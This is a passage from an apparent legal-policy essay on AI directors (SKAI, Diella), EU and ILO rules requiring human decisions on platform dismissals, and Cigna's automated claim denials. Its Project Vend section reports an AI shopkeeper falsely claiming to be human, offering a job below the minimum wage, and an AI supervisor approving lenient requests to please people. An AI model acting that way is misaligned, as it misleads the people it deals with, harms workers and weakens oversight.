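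A report doesn't protect the board if the person presenting it doesn't understand it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board had approved the sale of its company at a meeting of about two hours, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who knew little about the basis for the price. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent and could not use his talk as a defense. A finance director who presents a program's figure but can't say what data it used is in much the same position as that chief executive. Buchanan's standard, that managers should understand the basis for a program's decisions and be willing to override them, is therefore fairly close to what a careful board already has to do.

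But human directors are less accountable than this case suggests. Delaware later allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Insurance often covers much of their remaining liability. Where such exemptions are common, it is a weak argument to say that directors should be human because humans fear having to pay for their mistakes.

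### SKAI and its disputed vote

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of its board "with voting rights". The fund holds large stakes in the national oil and gas company, the uranium producer and the airline Air Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. According to Euronews (2025), SKAI can vote on strategy, finance and governance.

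Later that month, the prime minister chaired SKAI's first board meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (agenda in Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025)). Khodjayev (2025) had reported beforehand, in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, that SKAI would take part "under a testing regime". In August 2026 the fund's website still listed SKAI as a board member, along with seven people.

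The appointment seems to conflict with Kazakh company law. Article 54 of the law *On joint stock companies*, in Adilet's translation, says that "an individual only" may be a director and forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else.

In its defence, the fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, replied that this law determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and that the general company law applies wherever the special law has no rule. If the fund were right, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director.

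On that reading SKAI probably has no valid vote, although a Kazakh court could side with the fund. Whether its vote counts matters only when the people are closely divided. Suppose one of the seven is absent, the other six split three to three over a bond issue, and SKAI votes in favour. If its vote counts, the motion passes four to three. Otherwise the motion has no majority, unless the fund's charter gives the chairman a casting vote and he supports it.

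A director who was absent or voted against the decision could then challenge it in court. A shareholder could also sue if the decision infringed its rights, but the only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Investors who bought the bonds would have no such right and might learn only later that the decision was doubtful. Ospanov advises people who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court sets a decision aside.

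SKAI also can't do a director's work alone, because somebody has to upload the documents and set it up for each meeting. If the board votes by post, somebody has to fill in SKAI's ballot, and Ospanov warns that a court might regard this as forbidden delegation. The staff who choose the documents could affect the vote more than anybody who votes openly, even though they aren't directors and don't owe a director's duties.

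It is hard to see how SKAI is independent. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the company so that they can question its managers. The fund's employees maintain SKAI, it runs on a computer owned by one of the fund's companies, and it learned from the past decisions of the board it is meant to question. In its annual report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for a set of AI assistants in areas such as procurement and personnel, so a sceptic could reasonably regard SKAI as an office tool rather than a director.

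International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, gave a system called Aiden Insight a simpler role as a board observer, which can follow discussions and offer analysis. An observer doesn't vote, and the directors can ignore its advice. This arrangement may provide most of the benefit that Samruk-Kazyna expects from SKAI without risking the validity of any decision.

### Diella, a minister without an office

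Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" in September 2025. Associated Press' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that the system, Diella, had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. As minister, it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

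Two presidential decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, Diella, but gave Diella no power of its own. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament nevertheless asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution.

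The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, without deciding whether a computer can be a minister. As *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains, the judges held that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule for the court to review. They also held that the members of parliament could not bring a dispute about the powers of state bodies, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

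In its reasons, however, the court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no ability to act independently. It found nothing in the decrees that made Diella a member of the government. The constitutional conditions for becoming a minister therefore did not apply to it, according to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

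Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government had broken this rule by presenting Diella, a program, as a minister. The majority thought the rule did not apply because nobody had appointed the program to any position. The government can keep calling Diella a minister as long as it does not legally make the program one.

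The majority wrote that using a technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and that the official who holds the power is always responsible for what is done with it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

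Suppose a builder offers to repair a road for €4 million and loses to a rival who asks for €5 million, because Diella scored the rival's bid higher. The builder can challenge the authority that awarded the contract. The authority would have to justify the extra €1 million, because it can't defend itself by saying that Diella chose the winner. This might be difficult if its staff had only copied the score.

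As Rama claims, Diella itself can't take bribes, but people decide what counts as a good bid and what information it receives. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports corruption investigations involving the system's creators. The actor whose face and voice Diella uses has sued the government. She told reporters her contract covered only the assistant on the public services website, according to Tirana Times.

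### An AI shopkeeper

SKAI and Diella provide little evidence about whether a computer can manage anything, because people make the important decisions in both cases. An experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs provides better evidence. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how one of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose what to stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

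The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and refused when employees tried to make it order harmful things. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, an item that cost $10 and normally sold for $12 brought in $9.

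The model also briefly seemed to believe it was human. It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The model was not a legal person, so it could not have signed a binding contract. Only the two companies could own the stock or owe money to a supplier.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models, better records of costs and stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. By December 2025 the shop had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic had also added a second AI agent as chief executive. The chief executive reduced the number of discounts, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same kind of model and tended to try to please people, a problem that a company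 should expect when it uses one program to supervise another.

In its only attempt at hiring, after a report of shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In another case, the agents were ready to agree a price for onions months ahead of delivery, until someone told them about a 1958 law against trading in onion futures. Human shopkeepers might not know about the onion law either, but most would know that there is a minimum wage.

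The experiment is only weak evidence that computers can't manage. The model that made the mistakes of early 2025 has since been replaced by several newer generations, and ordinary business procedures fixed many of them. There was also no comparison with a human manager running the same shop for customers who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. But selling snacks to colleagues is much easier than running a warehouse, where a manager's mistake can lead to someone losing their job. The minimum wage offer is probably the most worrying result, because the model made it confidently and the employee would have borne the loss.

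However well a model ran the shop, it would still lack the legal power to employ anyone.

### Proposals for AI directors

Some scholars want company law to give computers that power. In 2014 the American law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed the earliest version of the idea, which would let a company hire another company, rather than a computer, to serve on its board, or preferably as the whole board. Such a *board service provider* could employ specialists, and shareholders could sue it if it did the job badly. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), Bainbridge argued that limiting boards to natural persons prevents useful experiments.

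A provider of this kind could also cast votes that an AI system recommends, and the provider's own property would be available to pay for mistakes. Unlike software with its own bank account, the provider would have a reason to correct the system.

Daeenabi argues in a Hastings Law Journal note that American corporations should be free to choose AI systems, as well as people and organisations, as directors. The note describes the requirement that directors be natural persons as a departure from freedom of contract, the principle that people may arrange their business as they like, and says many of the reasons for the requirement are historical. No company would have to appoint an AI director, so shareholders who distrusted the idea could refuse it or invest elsewhere.

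This argument is strongest where the shareholders bear the losses, because they chose the risk. But a board's mistakes also harm workers, lenders and neighbours, who have no vote on who sits on it. For example, the shareholders' freedom to appoint an AI director does not help a warehouse worker whose employer closes after a foolish takeover.

Compulsory insurance could help these people, and an insurer would have a reason to test a program before covering it. But many boards might use the same program. Suppose one provider supplies it to 400 companies, and a flaw leads each to overpay by $5 million for an acquisition. The losses total $2 billion. If the provider and its insurer can pay $50 million between them, each company recovers 2.5% of what it lost. Human directors also follow fashions, but 400 separate boards are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same month.

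An AI director might avoid some human conflicts of interest, because it has no shares to sell and no friends who want a contract. But its supplier may have both, and could adjust the program to favour the supplier's other customers without the shareholders noticing. A law that allowed AI directors would need conflict-of-interest rules for suppliers, similar to those that already apply to directors.

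A law allowing AI directors would also have to define what the shareholders had elected, because a supplier may replace the model behind an AI director several times during a three-year term. If the new version votes for a merger that the old one would have opposed, the shareholders in effect have a new director they did not elect. The law could require a new vote after every update, which would be slow, or forbid updates during the term, which would leave known faults in place.

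## 2021 to 2026: the European rule that a human being must decide dismissals

Company laws require board members to be human, but they still allow a board to let software dismiss staff. In 2024 the European Union adopted a rule that a human being must decide dismissals, though only for people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Some drivers had already gone to court over software that blocked them from working.

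### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber's drivers get their work through an app, so the company can dismiss a driver by deactivating an account. It told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of their case, there was no personal contact, and the drivers lost a significant part of their income.

Drivers won an early case in April 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that a court in Amsterdam held, in a short decision, that Uber had dismissed British drivers solely by automated processing. The court annulled the dismissals under Article 22 of the GDPR and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, a remedy that Article 22 does not mention.

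On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, had brought them for members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, one case concerned Uber's dismissal of four drivers. In the second, six drivers wanted data Uber held about them, and in the third, three drivers wanted data from Ola, a ride-hailing company based in India.

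Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's decisions. The lower court accepted this, but the Court of Appeal did not. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act".

The employee who conducts such a review may need to talk to the driver. Suppose the software reports that a driver took a long detour to raise the fare. He may have cheated the passenger, or the police may have closed a road. The employee can't tell which from the recorded route alone, however long the review takes.

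The court ordered an explanation of the automated dismissal of only two of the four drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, according to the union's account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The court also counted several everyday functions of the apps as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, along with Ola's "fraud probability score", which drivers had asked to see.

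The drivers had asked for information, so they won an explanation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court did not let the companies withhold relevant information as a trade secret. Uber still failed to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that daily rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

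Drivers need the company's records to prove that a review was symbolic, and these may become harder to get. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Under the proposal, a company could resist a request for personal data by arguing that the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. The study comes from a trade union institute and can only estimate what judges would have done.

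### Decisions that a human being must take

Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions that let a computer decide alone, but Article 10 has none. A platform can't let a computer decide alone to close an account, even if its contracts require this or its drivers have consented. Software may still recommend closing one.

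The directive covers a company only if organising individuals' work is an essential part of the service it provides. The service must also operate at least partly online, respond to customers' requests and involve automated monitoring or decisions. A food delivery app easily meets these conditions. The warehouse probably doesn't, because it stores goods rather than supplying a person to do a job for a customer. If so, the dismissed woman could not rely on Article 10.

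Even if the rule applied to her, the manager's ten-second click would be a difficult case, because Article 10 doesn't specify how thoroughly the human being must examine a file. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and to give those people the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work, which would help a manager who expects a reprimand each time he rejects a flag.

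Read literally, these requirements apply to staff who oversee and evaluate the system, who may not be the people who close accounts. But it would be odd to require training for checking a decision and not for making it. A court could also adopt the Amsterdam judges' reasoning and hold that a symbolic approval is not a decision by a human being, although those judges were interpreting the word "solely" in the GDPR, and Article 10 does not contain that word.

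The rule probably covers so few kinds of decisions because platforms make so many of the other kinds. Suppose a platform has 50,000 couriers who each make 20 deliveries a day. If a person spent one minute on each of the million assignments, the platform would need about 2,080 people working eight-hour days. If it suspends 500 couriers a month and a person spends an hour on each case, it needs three or four employees for that work.

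The line between assigning work and restricting an account isn't always clear. The directive's preamble describes a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Suppose a courier's rating falls and the software cuts her offers from 20 deliveries a day to 8. At €5 each, her daily income drops from €100 to €40, although her account is still open. She could argue that the platform has restricted her account and that a person should have made that decision. The platform would reply that the software merely chose a better-rated courier each time. Her argument seems stronger if the software applies a fixed penalty to low ratings, because the penalty limits her access to work regardless of which other couriers are available.

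The rule makes emergencies harder to handle. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, the platform needs someone on duty who can suspend him. A small company may struggle more than a large one to pay for a night shift. The directive makes no exception for short suspensions, which could have let a computer suspend an account for a few hours until a person looked at the case. Such an exception would have helped passengers, but drivers wrongly suspended by the software would have lost a night's earnings.

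### Explanation and review

Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation and a review, and covers many more decisions. It applies whenever software takes *or supports* a decision that significantly affects someone's work, including assignments, pay, working hours and promotion. A platform can't avoid Article 11 by having an employee approve the result, as it might try to do to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

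The person can ask for an oral or written explanation, and the platform must provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons. For the most serious decisions, the platform must also give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. Anyone who requests a review must receive a precise written answer within two weeks.

| Decision supported by software | Must a human being take it? | Written reasons without a request? | Explanation and review on request? |
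|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspending or closing an account** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Refusing to pay for completed work** | Only if it is as harmful as a suspension | Yes | Yes |
| **Setting the price of a delivery** | Usually not | Only if it affects an essential part of the contract | Yes, if the effect is significant |
| **Choosing which courier gets a delivery** | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if the effect is significant |

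If the software underpays a courier by 30 cents on every delivery, she therefore has to notice the error and complain. At 20 deliveries a day, she would lose €6, or about €1,300 over 220 working days. An explanation of how the software sets prices could reveal the mistake, but few people will ask about a payment that is 30 cents too low. The directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. An evaluation could reveal a small error that affects thousands of couriers, which no single complaint would show.

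Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews requires only that the platform reply, without saying who must examine the case. A platform might try to reply with a letter that a language model wrote and nobody read. The heading and the duty to provide a contact person both count against reading the article to allow this.

The time limits for review and correction can also conflict. A platform must correct a decision that infringes someone's rights within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Suppose it closes a driver's account on 1 March and the driver requests a review on 10 March. The platform has two weeks to answer, until 24 March, but on the most natural reading it should have corrected the decision by 15 March. National legislatures could fix this by counting the two weeks for correction from the end of the review.

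Article 11 also leaves out self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online intermediaries. That regulation's provisions on human review apply to them instead. Article 10 has no such exclusion, so a person must still decide whether to close their accounts.

### When a computer closes an account anyway

Article 10 imposes a duty on the platform, but the directive doesn't declare a deactivation by a computer void, leaving national law to determine whether it has any legal effect. If a decision infringes someone's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. Data protection authorities can fine platforms for breaking Articles 7 to 11, up to the same maximum as under the GDPR.

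If a courier wins in court ten weeks after the software closed her account, what she receives could depend on whether the closure was void or merely broke a rule of procedure. If it was void, she has a good claim to her lost earnings. If it merely broke a rule of procedure, the platform may argue that a person would have made the same decision, so the breach caused her no loss. A self-employed courier would also have to show that the platform would have offered her enough work to earn the amount she claims.

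It is also unclear what correcting the decision means. The courier would want her account back, but the platform might instead ask an employee to review the file and confirm the closure. A human being would then have made the decision, but ten weeks late. If the employee knows that reopening the account would cost the company ten weeks of the courier's earnings, the second decision is unlikely to be independent.

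The directive makes a breach easier to prove, but only for someone who has already gone to court. National courts must be able to order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material, so a driver could ask for the log of who closed the account and how long they had the file open.

The directive also presumes that a person is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. An employee can also use national law on unfair dismissal, which covers whether the reasons were good enough, not only who decided. This helps a driver whom a person dismissed for a bad reason more than Article 10 does.

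### Three countries by the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late.

The delay affects most of the 43 million or so people who do platform work in the Union. Until their country passes a law, they generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. They can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, but they have to prove that no person had any real influence on the decision.

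The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late. Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the Union will weaken the platform directive. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. A government that expects a rewrite may rather risk a fine than pass a law it would soon have to amend.

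A country can meet the deadline and still get the rule wrong. In November, Greece's labour ministry submitted a bill to parliament that would require human oversight of significant employment decisions, according to Dnews' *Greece Moves to Rein In AI-Driven Workplace Decisions, Strengthen Gig Worker Rights*. "Human oversight" may be a journalist's paraphrase, but the wording would matter in a statute. A supervisor who watches a system close 200 accounts a day and occasionally intervenes is overseeing it, but Article 10 requires a person to make all 200 decisions.

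Readers of the Commission's own summary could make the same mistake. As The Brussels Times reported it on the day of the deadline, the summary mentioned access to human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them, which are the rights in Article 11. A law that provided only those rights would let a computer close an account before a person reviewed the decision.

### From platforms to other workplaces

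Other employers also use software to manage people. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized companies in the Union, in which 42% already used artificial intelligence or algorithmic management. Asked about current uses, 36% mentioned monitoring performance. These figures don't show how many companies let software decide on dismissals.

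The European Parliament has asked for a law that would cover all workers. In November 2025 its employment committee voted 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions, for a proposal by the Polish member Andrzej Buła. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*, the committee demanded that employers not hire or fire workers *solely* on the basis of an algorithm's decision. That wording resembles Article 22 of the GDPR more than Article 10 of the platform directive, so it could lead to the same disputes about symbolic reviews.

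The full Parliament adopted the report in December, by a large majority according to the trade union federation industriAll Europe. Parliament can't propose such a law itself, and its resolution places no duty on employers. The resolution is a political request to the Commission, as Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out.

The Commission was meanwhile preparing a Quality Jobs Act. The Commission must consult employers' organisations and unions twice before proposing a law on working conditions. The first consultation, from December 2025 to January 2026, drew replies from 12 union and 22 employers' organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* (2026). The second ran from 20 July to 28 September, and its ideas on algorithmic management included human control, limits on excessive monitoring and more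 openness about automated decisions.

None of this settled whether the Act would contain a reservation rule. In August, Angene (2026) wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that it was not yet clear whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area it had consulted on. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's vice-president for social rights, hoped to adopt the proposal, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. At the start of that month, the Commission was still preparing to present it, according to Castania in *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*.

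Unions want more than the platform directive provides. The European Trade Union Confederation's *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* calls for a separate directive on AI at work based on a "human-in-control" principle. The article in Social Europe also argues that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, and should bargain with workers over a system before introducing it. Bargaining could prevent errors that a person deciding individual cases would miss. If the warehouse had discussed its limit of eight absences with a union, somebody would probably have asked about protected leave.

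Employers have mostly objected to new rules in general. In October, Lilliehöök's *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?* set out the position of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which wants simpler rules and respect for national systems. Sweden's system leaves much of working life to agreements between unions and employers. The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan was fairly content with the Commission's early thinking on algorithms. Its labour director, quoted in Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*, called the account of the opportunities and challenges balanced, while the plans on subcontracting worried Polish businesses most.

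Subcontracting was also the main subject of a union rally in Brussels on 1 December. According to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, 800 people took part, and the three federations that organised it said they would judge the Act by what it did about subcontracting and labour agencies. A rule on automated dismissals may therefore meet less resistance than other parts of the Act, but negotiators could also easily trade it away.

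Most employers would have to change little under a reservation rule, because a manager already signs their dismissals. So would the warehouse, if the rule only required that a person make the decision. Written reasons would probably help the worker more, because she could use a list of her absences, given to her on the day of her dismissal, to point out the protected leave at once.

### What the AI Act adds

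The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, already applies to some of this software outside platform work. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended for recruiting, promoting, monitoring or dismissing workers. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. An employer that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

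The duties on suppliers are a useful addition because an employer can't easily redesign a program it has bought. If the approval screen shows only a name and a button, the manager may be unable to see why the software selected someone. But the Act doesn't require a human being to decide dismissals. An employer could comply with its oversight duties while letting a system make decisions that a person can stop, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this.

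The Act also doesn't cover some tools for managing workers because, as Social Europe notes, they fall outside its definition of AI. The warehouse's software is probably one of them, because people wrote its rule in full. A program that learned from past dismissals would be covered. The simple program can do just as much harm if it counts a worker's leave by mistake, although its error is easier to find.

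The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, The National Law Review reported that month. Suppliers have more time to prepare, but until then employers can use systems that don't meet the design requirements.

### The global treaty of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for such work. The convention binds only countries that ratify it.

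Articles 13 to 15 deal with automated management, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*. Platforms must tell workers about the systems that monitor them or generate decisions about their work. If an automated decision has a significant adverse outcome, workers can request a written explanation. In cases such as non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, they can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement".

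The treaty gives workers a right to request a review, so a computer may still close a driver's account and leave him without income from the platform until someone answers his request. The treaty also does not define "appropriate". *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), an early legal analysis, describes the requirement as "meaningful human review", but a government could accept much less and claim to comply.

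The treaty would probably have lost some support if it had included a rule on who makes decisions. The vote was 406 to 8, with 38 abstentions, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. Bot Populi reports that even without such a rule, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and 14 others abstained, including those of Britain, India and Japan. The ILO's 1997 code of practice was stricter, since it opposed basing decisions about workers solely on automated processing of their data, but employers did not have to follow it.

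## 2023 to 2026: decisions reserved to doctors, lawyers and commanders

The European platform directive lets any human being close a driver's account, but some rules require the decision maker to hold a particular qualification or office. In California, for example, only a licensed human being may practise medicine (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, August 2026). American health insurers have worked under such rules for years. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

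### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handled this duty. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", picked out claims that did not match the list and sent them to a *medical director*, a company doctor who reviews claims. According to former employees, medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

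At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims over two months. The warehouse manager's ten-second click took about eight times as long as one of these reviews. At five minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 doctors full time for the two months.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal in a letter saying that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was the way to find one. Reading a patient's file therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

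Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether or not they were right.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because refusing one after review by a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so a law requiring one for each claim would have given Cigna good reason to keep paying for the test. Some of those tests would have been unnecessary, and customers would have borne the cost. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, argued that everyone stands to gain when insurers refuse unneeded care.

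Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That distinction matters little under a rule that a doctor must decide, because a 1.2-second review is equally short whether the doctor uses an algorithm or a printed list.

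### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their health plans promised them a decision by a medical director and that state law required one. Cigna responded that such lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how and when it uses PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

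In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the first major ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because the judge found that the system had not handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence. As in the Amsterdam drivers' case, the company held the records that would show who or what had made the decision.

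The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, according to Cigna. He let some patients continue with claims for breach of duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) connects that decision to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued, so the Californian court has not yet decided whether a doctor who signs refusals at this speed has made the decisions. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

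### SB 1120 and a rule in Maryland

The patients relied on an existing California provision, which also appears in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). Under this provision, no individual may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary except a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". An insurer could argue that this wording did not cover software, because a program is not an individual.

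Under California's SB 1120, which the governor signed on 28 September 2024, software may not "deny, delay or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). A licensed professional must decide each patient's case individually. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that software may still help with the review.

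Supporters call the law the Physicians Make Decisions Act, though it also allows other licensed professionals to decide. The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024) describes it as requiring a physician to *review* each refusal. That understates the law, since a reviewer may only be checking a decision a computer has already made.

The bill's author, State Senator Becker, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's medical history or needs. This argument about ability doesn't fit the Cigna case well, because a medical director who never opens a patient's file doesn't know the patient's history either.

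Cigna's practice would have satisfied a rule that required only a licensed doctor's signature. The requirement of an individual determination is harder to meet. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. One click would be hard to describe as 50 separate determinations. The old provision may already have forbidden Cigna's practice, which is one of the questions in the lawsuit.

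Maryland's law on employer-bought health plans requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. The rule applies to a careless doctor whether or not a computer is involved, but to enforce it, a regulator has to find out how the doctor worked. California's ban on refusals by software is easier to enforce when an insurer leaves doctors out altogether.

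### AB 1979: keeping the ability to judge

California extended the idea from insurers to clinics and hospitals in AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, the same day as the No Robo Bosses Act on automated firing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), contains two main rules:

- When AI informs a patient's care, the clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".
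- The clinic may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a patient home. Under the first rule, the doctor must be able to keep the patient in, but the rule doesn't expressly require the doctor to consider doing so. According to the May edition of the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), an earlier version of the bill, from April, would have banned clinical decisions based solely on such software and required the clinic to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving its output.

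The legislature therefore replaced a duty to ensure judgement with a duty to preserve the opportunity for it. Some summaries miss this change. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), for instance, says the Act ensures that a provider exercises independent judgement. A doctor who approves everything within a second might satisfy the new duty, but a court could still hold that the software had performed the clinical function independently, which the Act also prohibits.

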